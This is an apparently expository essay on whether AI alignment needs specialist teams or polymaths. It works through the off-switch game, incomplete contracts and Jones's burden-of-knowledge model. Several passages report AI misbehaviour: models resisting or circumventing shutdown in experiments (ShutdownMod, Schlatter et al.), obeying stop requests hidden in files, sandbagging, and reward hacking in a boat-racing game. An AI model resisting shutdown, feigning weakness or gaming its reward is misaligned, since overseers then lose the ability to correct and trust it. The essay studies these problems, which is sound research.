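# Could a Few Specialists from Different Fields Solve AI Alignment, or Does It Need One Generalist?

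## The question and the terms

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. The work touches machine learning, decision theory, economics and philosophy, and people who care about it disagree over who is able to do it. One position in that disagreement is a short argument for small teams of specialists. It has three premises:

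1. Alignment needs research-level knowledge of several fields.
2. Almost nobody has research-level knowledge of all of them.
3. A few people who each know one field can join what they know, and so do the work of the missing person who knows everything.

If all of that is right, a small team of specialists looks like the only way to get alignment solved.

Each premise can fail on its own, and the consequences differ. Some researchers expect alignment to be almost entirely a machine learning problem. If they are right, machine learning specialists can work on it without experts from other fields, and it hardly matters how few of them also know economics. If a determined person can master four fields in a reasonable time, it makes sense to find or train such people, and a team is convenient but not necessary. It may also be impossible for a team to combine its members' knowledge, perhaps because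 the decisive idea comes only to someone who already has all of it. Then the team fails however good its members are, and the shortage of people who know all the relevant fields becomes a real obstacle. Even if every premise holds, "only way" is too strong. If five specialists could solve alignment, five hundred people making separate attempts might solve it too, possibly sooner.

The view that alignment needs several fields is widespread. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and funds research on it, writes that progress "won't come from one discipline alone". A review of the research literature, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), found that authors often treat the subject as interdisciplinary. This agreement is weak evidence, because nobody has solved alignment and so nobody can check which fields the solution drew on. The same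 review names translating ideas between domains as the main barrier to cooperation, which counts against the premise that specialists can join their knowledge.

Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation launched in June 2026, comes fairly close to making the whole argument. Its founders expect the largest gains from automated research to come from integrating "several deep ideas currently being developed in separated groups", and they want the people behind those ideas to work in one building and talk regularly. But they don't base their case on a shortage of polymaths, and they plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, which is more than a handful.

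### What alignment is, and what solving it could mean

Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. During training, the system produces outputs, a procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score stands in for what people want, so a system can learn to score well without doing what they want. It can also behave well on the kind of task it was trained on and badly on another.

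In a 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving described an example from Sparrow, a project at the AI company DeepMind in about 2022. The team's model mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they also trained it on poetry, its factual answers stayed clean, but it wrote horribly racist poems. One anecdote about an old model doesn't prove much, and Irving allows that better models may generalise better. The worry is about systems that surpass human ability, because people can no longer judge their outputs and all the evidence of good behaviour comes from systems people could still supervise.

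Short definitions of alignment leave a lot unspecified. OpenAI's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes the goal as AI systems that "reliably do things that people want them to do". Lau, Irving and colleagues start from nearly the same words in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a write-up of a talk Irving gave in October 2025, and then ask which humans, on which topics, and what "want" means. They add that alignment isn't the only problem people must solve for AI to go well.

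In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines "solving" for the hard case of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task. People have solved the problem if they build superintelligent agents, can safely get the main benefits of those agents' abilities, and avoid a "loss of control", in which AI systems acting against everyone's intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. Carlsmith distinguishes this from two lesser outcomes. People *handle* the problem if they build such agents but can use them safely only for some tasks, such as mathematics research, and *avoid* it if they never build them.

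Carlsmith deliberately sets a modest standard. It does not require safety at every level of capability or safety that lasts forever, because safe superintelligent systems could help with whatever comes next. This affects who can do the work, since reaching the first safe superintelligent system is a smaller job than finishing the theory of safe minds.

People in the field have at least three kinds of result in mind when they talk about success.

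One is a theory with guarantees. Resolution's founders say the ideal is a way to build superintelligence with a proof, obtained beforehand, that it is safe, but they expect to settle for much less. They hope for an *asymptotic guarantee*, which is a proof that a training procedure converges to an acceptably low chance of unsafe behaviour if quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. Theorists have such proofs for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks, the kind of system behind current AI, and Resolution does not aim to produce one for them. It plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, and then to bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as it can.

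Another is a training method that works in practice, whether or not anyone can prove that it must work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving sketches the leading companies' plan, which is to train a model towards a generally good character, use AI systems to help supervise the training of stronger ones, and monitor the result closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this could work, but knows of no strong argument that it will.

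The remaining kind of result is evidence that the problem is too hard. Lau and colleagues count this as useful because it would inform policy, deployment decisions and estimates of how much time people need. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that the goal is misguided because it presumes a stable, identifiable set of human values and because any version concrete enough to state is unsolvable. Großmann also argues that much of the harm will come from interactions among many people and many AI systems, so fixing each system individually would not prevent it. If so, a team could solve alignment and still leave much of the danger in place.

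The three kinds of result require different people. A proof needs mathematicians and theorists, and a working training method needs machine learning engineers with access to large models. Someone in almost any field could find an obstacle. People probably disagree about teams partly because they are picturing different results.

The answer also depends on how the alignment problem behaves, which nobody knows. Lau and colleagues describe two extreme possibilities. In "Adversaria", capable systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so one weak part can be fatal. In "Basinland", training tends to pull a system that is already nearly right the rest of the way, and several partial solutions can add up to a whole one. Specialists working on separate parts would have a much easier time in Basinland. In Adversaria, someone has to understand how all the parts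 fit together, and a divided team may not include such a person.

### The fields and the people

The argument for specialist teams usually names four fields:

- Machine learning studies how computer programs can learn from data and feedback.
- Decision theory studies what an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants.
- Economics studies how people and organisations with different interests and information respond to incentives and share out scarce resources.
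- Philosophy studies, among much else, what values are, what makes an action right, and what people mean by words such as "intend" and "know".

The list need not stop at four fields. The UK AI Security Institute mentions cognitive science, learning theory and information theory. Lau and colleagues would like to hear from complexity theorists (who study how hard problems are for computers) and physicists. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* includes psychology, law, history, sociology, anthropology and political science. Each added field makes people who know them all scarcer, so a team looks more necessary, but it also gives the team another technical language to translate, which makes it less likely to succeed.

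A *specialist* has research-level knowledge of one field, meaning enough to contribute to it. A *generalist* works across several fields, usually with less depth in each. A *polymath* is the strongest form of generalist, with research-level knowledge of every field a problem needs. Who counts as a polymath therefore depends on the problem. If alignment needed only machine learning and decision theory, someone with research-level knowledge of both would qualify.

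*Working knowledge* of a field is enough to read its papers and use its results, but not to extend it. An economist with working knowledge of machine learning could read a paper on a new training method and build its results into a model of incentives, but couldn't invent the next method. An *integrator* is a team member whose job is to connect the specialists' work and check that the parts fit. A specialist with enough working knowledge of the neighbouring fields might fill this role without being a generalist. "Generalist" here describes a person's knowledge, though AI safety recruiters in 2026 also use the word for operations staff, programme managers and founders.

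With these terms there are four arrangements to compare.

- One polymath does the central work alone. Nothing has to pass between heads, but nobody else is in a position to catch the mistakes.
- A handful of specialists work together, each answering for one field, and they sort out the connections among themselves.
- A handful of specialists work with an integrator, who may know less than any of them about their own subjects but is responsible for the whole.
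- A large field makes many separate bets. No one person or team has to hold the full picture, and the hope is that one bet pays off or that several turn out to fit together.

Real groups rarely match one of these exactly. In 2012 the Singularity Institute, a small California nonprofit, described its plan for a research team in a post called *Building toward a Friendly AI team* ("Friendly AI" was then the usual term for aligned AI). The post asked for people with about the mathematical ability of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist who were also altruistic, trustworthy, unusually rational and committed to reducing AI risk. It conceded that the number of such people on Earth "may be very close to 0". A commenter read the plan as one philosophy-oriented person surrounded by mathematicians, and asked who would catch the philosopher's mistakes. The commenter preferred either an even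 split or a balance of skills in every recruit. The second option would produce a team of generalists, which falls between the lone polymath and the handful of specialists.

Resolution also combines elements of the integrator and the many separate bets. Its research directors have substantial autonomy over their own areas and report to Irving.

### Where the question came from

Early work on AI alignment came from a few people who read across fields, some of them outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, when he was about twenty. He never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. The notes in *Generalist tendencies in people with a single cause area focus* quote him on teaching himself neuroscience, evolutionary psychology, evolutionary biology, Bayesian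 probability and physics, in that order. He raised the question of teams early, writing in a July 2001 mailing-list message that coding AI would need "deep understanding from everyone on the team".

In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom became director of the new Future of Humanity Institute, an interdisciplinary centre within Oxford's philosophy faculty. He published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014, and the institute closed in April 2024.

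The Singularity Institute, meanwhile, was still trying to assemble its team. According to notes from February 2011, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy later put online, Yudkowsky planned to attend a conference on artificial general intelligence, hoping to make connections for a team "down the line". Louie Helm, a staff member, published *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* in January 2013. Helm had first thought Friendly AI was a programming problem but had come to see it as mostly a mathematical one, and advised newcomers to study mathematics and theoretical computer science.

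The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that same year. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that by October 2013 the mathematician Paul Christiano was developing work on probability and logic that had come out of a workshop the previous November. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, co-wrote the 2014 paper *Corrigibility*, which he and Yudkowsky credit with introducing the term "AI alignment problem".

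Industrial laboratories entered the field in the second half of the 2010s. Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and in 2019 OpenAI announced plans to hire social scientists to work on alignment full time. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving describes leading a team at OpenAI and a scalable alignment team at DeepMind before moving to the British government's institute.

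For a long time, few people worked on alignment. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, put the count at roughly 300 researchers, against perhaps 100,000 people working to make machine learning more capable. After the 2025 talk, Lau and colleagues gave a compatible estimate of a few thousand person-years of alignment research in total, most of it on a handful of approaches. The field has grown quickly since then, and more than twenty research fellowships were expected to train a total of 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026.

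Government money came last. The UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced an international research fund in July of that year with over £15 million, which has since grown to more than £27 million. In June 2026 researchers from the institute's alignment team joined with Timaeus, a small organisation that applies a branch of mathematical learning theory to alignment, to start a nonprofit. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461*, a newsletter on AI research, under the nonprofit's original name, Sequent. The nonprofit, now called Resolution, has Irving as chief scientist, and its founders include Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Within months, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reported $108 million in base funding from the philanthropic funder and another $52 million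 that depends on hiring and on how much computing the researchers turn out to need.

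## What machine learning, decision theory, economics and philosophy each contribute to alignment

The argument for specialist teams assumes that alignment needs research-level knowledge of several fields. One way to test that assumption is to see how much each field helps to solve a single alignment problem. A suitable problem is whether an AI system should let a person switch it off, because computer scientists, philosophers and people trained in economics have all written about this question.

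An off switch is a less reliable safeguard than it seems, because almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so once it's switched off, so it has a reason to avoid that even if nobody built in a wish to survive. Alignment researchers call a system *corrigible* if, roughly, it tolerates people's attempts to turn it off or change it and doesn't deceive them.

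### Should an AI let a person switch it off?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced the problem to a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure whether the action it is considering is good for her. It moves first, and can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to allow the action or press the off switch.

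Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off yields 0. If the human can always tell a good action from a bad one, the robot can wait for her to allow the action if it is good or press the off switch if it is bad. Waiting then yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. So the robot should wait and not disable the switch, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

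That is decision theory's contribution. The extra 4 is the value of the information in the human's choice, and free information never hurts someone who can act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Earlier work had at best made a machine indifferent to its off switch. But the proof assumes a lot, including that the human has good judgement and that the robot's goal is to serve her.

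If the human instead errs at rate *r* in both cases, waiting yields 6 × (1 - *r*) - 4 × *r* = 6 - 10*r*, which is better than acting only when *r* is below 0.4. That threshold is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, so in this example the robot defers only to someone who errs less often than it does. A robot that is 95% sure that its action is right would override anyone who errs more than one time in twenty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

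An economist would ask why the human errs, because errors respond to incentives. If an employer blames the supervisor for every accident and gives her no credit for successes, she will press the off switch too readily. Suppose she stops every bad action but also a share *q* of the good ones. Waiting for her then yields 6 × (1 - *q*), so the robot does better to bypass her once *q* exceeds two thirds. If her bonus instead depends on keeping the machine running, she may let bad actions through. Even if she allows all of them, waiting yields 2, the same as acting, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch, although it no longer protects anyone. A single error rate does not distinguish between these two supervisors.

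Private information can also lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. *The Oversight Game* (2025) attributes this finding to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a later extension of the off-switch game. For example, a robot that has spotted a fire its supervisor can't see expects her to stop it at the wrong moment. Making the robot less sure of itself doesn't solve the problem, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants waits more often and achieves less.

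These numbers all measure what the action is worth "to the human", and a philosopher would ask which human. If the robot belongs to a factory owner, the action might be worth +10 to her and -30 to the people living downstream. She leaves the switch alone, the robot goes ahead, and every condition of the theorem holds. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats this as a separate source of misalignment, alongside badly specified objectives and unequal information, and removing one of the three doesn't remove the others. An older question is whether a number can capture what matters to a person, who may want things she will regret or hold values she refuses to trade off.

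Philosophers also look for missing premises. Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent will try to prevent its own shutdown if it prefers the outcomes it expects from continuing to run. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that preferences can change when someone makes a request. His dog wants to eat what it found on the pavement, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be a disaster, so an agent with some regard for people's wishes may then prefer to stop. The argument from the theorem to catastrophe therefore needs a further premise, that future systems will badly misunderstand those wishes or hardly care about them. Thorstad's reply leaves open whether that premise is true.

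That is a question for machine learning. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes an AI system that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Engineers don't write a network's goals or beliefs, so they can't just enter 0.6 and 0.4. Researchers also don't agree on what training produces by default. *The Veto Variable* (2026) sets out Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference could make it stable, so that training corrects small lapses, but finds no result that settles the matter.

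Engineers can test how models behave. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work, mostly on programming tasks. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models and gave the models a tool for checking that a request carried the operator's digital signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the openly available Qwen 3.8 27B on one set.

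Very little of this resembles the robot's calculation. When Kimi K3 was warned that its budget was nearly gone and told to stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On one set of tasks, about half the non-compliant responses gave no reason. The closest match was doubt about whether the request was genuine, which is a little like doubting the human's judgement, but few of the models that expressed this doubt used the tool that could have settled it. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, so these tests can't rule out such a calculation, but they do show that a designer can't rely on it.

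The same experiment shows a mistake that someone who knew only machine learning might easily make, which is to try to make models corrigible by training them only to obey more stop requests. That would push a model towards stopping for anybody. Biyani and colleagues also hid stop requests in files and query results that the models read while working, where stopping is the wrong response. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the more obedient models, stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden requests. Qwen ignored all 32, but without the signature tool it also disobeyed 47.5% of genuine requests on the same set of tasks.

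The off-switch game shows what is wrong with that. Waiting is better than acting only because the human's choice depends on whether the action is good. If strangers can press the switch for reasons of their own, the robot learns nothing about the action from a press, *r* is 0.5, and waiting yields 1, which is less than acting yields. A decision theorist would see this quickly but might not think of a signature check, which comes from computer security, a fifth field.

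### Incomplete contracts

Economists have studied delegation for decades as the *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent, such as an employee, who has different interests or knows different things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that their game resembles this problem. Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, then developed the comparison at length in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018).

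In theory, a principal could write a *complete contingent contract*, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. In practice nobody can. The reward function that steers an AI system in training is a contract of this kind, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons it goes wrong with the reasons contracts have gaps. Four of their parallels are:

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions are wrong |
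|---|---|
| People can't foresee every situation | Designers can't foresee every side effect |
| Thinking and drafting cost money | Design and engineering cost money |
| Courts can't verify some facts | Nobody knows how to teach some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |

OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. Economists accepted long ago that even careful drafting leaves gaps in a contract, and they study how to write the best contract despite those gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want reward designers to work the same way, expecting gaps even in carefully designed rewards.

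Economics sometimes advises weakening a reward that is easy to measure, which goes against an engineer's instincts. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a job has several parts and the principal can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable parts draw effort away from the rest. It can be better to pay a teacher a fixed salary than to pay for test scores, because a teacher paid for scores will neglect teaching creative problem-solving. For a self-driving car, this may mean rewarding speed less than one could, so that a weak and unreliable reward for considerate driving still has some effect. Stop requests are a similar case, because it is easier to count how many a model obeys than to score whether it obeyed the right ones.

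Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take their main proposal from law. In their example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and then one day a vase stands in its path. If the reward covers only boxes, the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract covers only boxes walks around it, because courts, customs and the worker's own sense of shame fill in what the contract leaves out. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can consult such outside norms. They consider programming the norms in as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because the right action depends on details such as whether the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment or the vase is sacred.

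This diagnosis is persuasive, but it doesn't tell an engineer what to build. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the incomplete-contracting paper as mostly a conceptual framework, and offers its own principal-agent model as a version that people can implement. Getting from the analogy to that method took eight years, which suggests that finding the right idea in another field may be less work than turning it into a method.

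### Robust contracts

The other borrowed idea comes with a theorem. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal who knows some of the actions her agent can take but suspects there are others. She sees only the output and judges each contract by the worst that could happen under it. Both care about their average monetary payoff, and the agent's pay can never fall below zero, an assumption economists call *limited liability*.

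Suppose the principal knows of one action the agent can take, which produces an output of 100 and costs him 25 in effort. She offers him half the output. The known action leaves him with 50 - 25 = 25, so he will switch to an unknown action only if it gives him at least that much. His half of the output must then be worth at least 25, and hers is equal, so she gets at least 25 whatever he chooses. Now suppose she instead pays him a flat 50 for any output of 60 or more. The known action still leaves him with 25, but if he discovers an effortless trick that reaches 60 slightly more than half the time and otherwise produces nothing, he will use it, and she will get about 5 on average.

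Carroll proved that no contract guarantees more than the best *linear* one, which pays a fixed share of output. The proof starts with an arbitrary contract, drawn as a curve of pay against output. Since the agent can gamble between outputs, his possible combinations of average output and average pay fill the region the curve encloses. He will never accept less than the known actions give him, which rules out the lower part of the region. The principal's worst case then lies on the edge of what remains. Carroll draws a straight line that touches the region at that point and never falls below the curve. Used as a contract, this line pays the agent at least as much as the original and gives the principal at least as good a guarantee. Any fixed payment can be removed, because it doesn't influence what the agent does. The best share is the square root of cost over output, here √(25/100), or one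 half.

This result attracts people who worry about AI because they, too, don't know everything a capable system can do. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) explains that the contract ties the two payoffs together, so any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal. If the result carried over to AI, a designer could reward a system with a fixed share of everything people care about, and unexpected new abilities would do no harm.

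It doesn't carry over, because the worst possible output in Carroll's model is zero. Suppose the agent can also destroy 1,000 of the principal's property. His pay can't go below zero, so he earns nothing whether he idles or sabotages, and has no financial reason to prefer idling. To give him one, the principal has to pay him for all the damage he doesn't do. Carroll notes in a footnote that the agent's share must then be measured from the worst possible output instead of from zero. The best share falls to about 15%, but it applies to 1,100 (the output of 100 plus the 1,000 of damage avoided), so the principal pays about 166 for an output of 100. The best contract is still a straight line, but in the worst case she loses about 207, so she would be better off hiring nobody.

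The guarantee also fails if an unknown action could give the agent a private gain of more than 75, the whole surplus from the known action. No contract then guarantees the principal anything. Carroll acknowledges this and warns against using the model where an agent might steal all the output. An AI system with its own goals could be such an agent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has made this gap a research problem. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a page of its research agenda, it notes that Carroll's result assumes away actions such as corporate sabotage, and asks which mechanism is best when making severe harm less likely also makes a model less useful.

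*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), funded by the institute's Alignment Project, takes up a related problem. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested participants produce a good outcome. The paper changes the field's standard assumptions to suit AI. In its model, the designer knows neither the AI system's goals nor its capabilities. A capable system can pretend to be weak, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*, but a weak one can't fake ability. Rewards may also cost nothing and have no upper limit, since the designer needn't pay the system wages.

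In one economic model of sandbagging, the designer tests a system and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable systems are also better aligned, she can do as well as if she had known everything about the system from the start. If more capable systems are worse aligned, she learns nothing useful from testing and can do no better than permit the same set of actions for every system. Economists can prove both results without studying an AI system, but someone has to study real systems to find out which result applies.

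### How the institute assigns problems to disciplines

The institute's *Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) is a rare attempt to set out which discipline should work on what. It lists eleven areas. Six are named after academic subjects or bodies of theory: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, and cognitive science. The other five are closer to the daily work of machine learning: interpretability (working out what happens inside a network), benchmark design, methods for training a model further and bringing out its abilities, guarantees for reinforcement learning, and AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned.

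Philosophy and decision theory have no heading of their own. This is weaker evidence against their usefulness than it seems, because the institute deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates, and philosophers have worked on AI safety from the beginning.

The economics page divides its problems into four groups. One covers what a strategic system would choose to reveal or hide. Another, which includes Carroll's theorem, covers rules that hold up when a system has unexpected abilities. The other two cover agents with limited reasoning ability, and AI systems that collude or make binding commitments to each other, perhaps by showing each other their code.

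Many of these problems need more than economics. UK AISI asks how a system that knows it is in training would behave in a *debate*, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a human judge can spot the truth. Economists usually treat a person's preferences as fixed, but training can change an AI system's preferences in response to what it says, so the system has a reason to say things that protect them. An economist can model that incentive, but needs machine learning researchers to find out how much real systems know about their own training. UK AISI also asks what "independent" must mean when a safety method relies on independent AI models to watch one another. A game theorist can define the term, but experiments are needed to show whether two models trained on much the same text meet the definition.

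### The case for machine learning alone

A sceptic could grant all this and still doubt that it matters much, because the methods that shape today's AI systems came mostly from machine learning researchers. In the best known, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Its predictions supply the scores for training. Engineers got this working without settling what human values are. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes the phrase "No need to solve human values" from a 2023 paper on supervising stronger models with weaker ones. In that paper, the phrase meant only that engineers could leave the hard philosophical questions for later and still avoid an egregious catastrophe.

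Experiments on the shutdown problem give the sceptic some support, because clearer instructions removed most of the resistance and writing them required no theorem. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models at the time got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were told to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared.

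Theory can also mislead. Thorstad criticises a result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár which implies that agents in some unfamiliar situations will very probably avoid shutdown. The result assumes that training does not constrain behaviour at all in situations the agent never met. Real models generalise better than that, and one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. Language models have likewise picked up a good deal of common sense about breakable objects, such as the vase, from human writing, without anyone giving them a theory of implied contract terms.

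The sceptic's case is fair for recent borrowings but weaker for old ones, because machine learning absorbed a lot of decision theory and economics long before anyone spoke of alignment. Maximising expected reward is a decision theorist's idea of rational choice. Most RLHF systems turn the scores of two outputs into a probability of preferring one, using the same S-shaped curve that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use for their error-prone human. Engineers can use such tools without knowing where they came from, much as they use calculus. Past success with current models is also weak evidence about systems that people can no longer check.

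### Assumptions already built into technical work

Several papers from 2026 argue that machine learning researchers' methods already commit them to positions in economics and philosophy. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They judged that 79% never define or describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% rely on some form of utility maximisation. They think this commits the field, without argument, to an economist's picture of people as individuals with stable preferences that can be measured on a single scale.

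Some of these figures follow from how the team chose the papers. They began with four well-known papers closely tied to learning from human feedback and kept work that cited them, so it is unsurprising that most of it maximises a reward. The team also did the annotation themselves, and they agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values. An unstated assumption does harm only if it is false in a way that matters, and some engineers state theirs openly. In its paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant trained with RLHF, OpenAI says that the method aligns the model with a particular group, mostly the company's labellers and researchers.

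Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, describe a case where the hidden assumption could change what people decide to build. They distinguish three things that researchers mean by alignment: that a system does its tasks reliably, that its use doesn't worsen harmful trends in society, and that it won't try to take control from people. Training a model to state fewer falsehoods makes it more reliable and helps against misinformation. Someone worried about takeover might object that the training also makes the model more competent, and perhaps better at deceiving its supervisors. Even if that objection is far-fetched, an engineer who reports "better alignment" has chosen one of these meanings over the others without an experiment to decide between them.

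LaCroix goes further and concludes that technical design alone cannot solve alignment, because it can't settle whose interests count. That is right if alignment includes fairness among everyone a system affects, but less clearly right if the goal is only to avoid AI systems that nobody can control, since those would harm both the factory owner and the people downstream.

### Which problems need several fields at once

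One field can handle a problem by itself once someone has stated it precisely enough for people in that field to check the answer. For example, an economist who has never trained a network could solve Carroll's problem with sabotage added, and other economists could verify the proof. Machine learning researchers can measure how often models obey signed stop requests. A philosopher can identify the assumptions in an argument about shutdown, as Thorstad did alone.

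Other problems are hard to divide this way, because an answer in one field depends on a fact or a choice from another. Choosing what to reward in training, for example, requires deciding whose interests count, predicting how a system will exploit gaps in the reward, and knowing what training can teach. Another such problem is whether a system more capable than its supervisors would still defer to an off switch. The off-switch game gives conditions for deference, but someone has to find out whether a trained system meets them and keeps meeting them as it learns. The sandbagging results need the same kind of check before anyone relies on them.

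Even these problems don't always need research-level knowledge of every field involved. Four computer scientists devised the off-switch game, and its core is a calculation from a first course in decision theory. Much of the work in this section needed only deep knowledge of one field and working knowledge of its neighbours, so the premise behind specialist teams is too strong as it stands. A careful reader with working knowledge of economics could find the assumptions that keep Carroll's theorem from applying to AI, which are in a footnote and a few paragraphs of discussion, but finding a theorem to replace it requires an economist's deeper knowledge.

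## How many fields one person can master

The case for specialist teams also assumes that almost nobody has research-level knowledge of all four fields. People have complained for centuries that there is too much for one person to know. Engelsberg Ideas' *The polymath in the age of specialisation* mentions four recent books titled *The Last Man Who Knew Everything*, each about a different person. The earliest subject is Athanasius Kircher, a 17th-century German Jesuit.

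This complaint is too old to show how hard it is to master four fields today. The economist Benjamin Jones stated it more precisely as the *burden of knowledge*, the hypothesis that as knowledge accumulates, each new researcher must spend longer learning or specialise more narrowly.

### Jones's model

People can inherit money and machines, but they have to acquire expertise from scratch and at a limited speed. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, built a model on this fact. In the model, each area of invention rests on several kinds of basic knowledge. Aeroplanes, for example, rest on fluid mechanics, thermodynamics and materials science. Jones arranges these kinds of knowledge around a circle with a circumference of 1. A researcher picks a starting point and learns a stretch of the circle. The length of that stretch is her *breadth*, *b*, so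 someone with *b* = 0.25 covers a quarter of the circle. The *depth*, *D*, is how much she has to learn at each point to reach the frontier. She learns *b* × *D* in total, and it costs her

*E* = (*bD*)^*e*

Here *e* is any positive number, not the mathematical constant. It sets how fast the cost rises as she learns more.

Alignment roughly fits this picture, with its four fields as the quarters of a circle. If each field takes 5 years to master on its own, learning all four takes 5 × 4^*e* years, which is 20 years if *e* = 1, 40 if *e* = 1.5 and 10 if *e* = 0.5. These values are only illustrations, and Jones doesn't estimate *e*. *E* in the model is also a cost rather than a length of time, although Jones reports that a longer version with study time makes the same predictions about researchers. The value of *e* could be above 1 if people forget their first field while learning their fourth,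 or below 1 if the fields share enough mathematics that each one makes the next easier.

The choice between a polymath and a team depends heavily on *e*. Four specialists training at the same time are ready after 5 years, for a total of 20 person-years of training. If *e* is 0.5, one polymath needs 10 years, which is twice as long but half the total training. If *e* is 1.5, the polymath needs 40 years, which is eight times as long and twice the total training.

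As knowledge gets deeper, the researchers in Jones's model could study for longer, but mostly they narrow their expertise. Breadth is useful to them because someone who knows more can combine more things and has more ideas. The value of a researcher's ideas grows with *b*^*k*, where *b* is her breadth, and the cost of her education grows with *b*^*e*. Because *k* is smaller than *e*, extra breadth eventually costs more than it earns. At the best choice of *b*, her education costs exactly *k*/*e* of what her ideas earn over her lifetime. With *k* = 0.5 and *e* = 1, for instance, she spends half.

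People also choose which area to enter. If researchers in a deep area earned less, fewer people would enter it, and the reduced competition would raise incomes there until they matched those elsewhere. Everyone in a generation therefore has the same lifetime income and spends the same amount on education, *E*, whatever the area. Because *E* is the same everywhere, so is breadth times depth, *b* × *D*, and researchers in an area twice as deep are half as broad. A team has to cover the whole circle to put an idea into practice, so it needs 1/*b* people, rounded up. If depth doubles, a team of four becomes a team of eight.

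Later generations are richer and study more, so they become narrower only if depth grows faster than the amount they learn. If incomes grow by 2% a year and *e* is 1, the amount each generation learns also grows by 2% a year, and researchers narrow only if depth grows by more than 2% a year.

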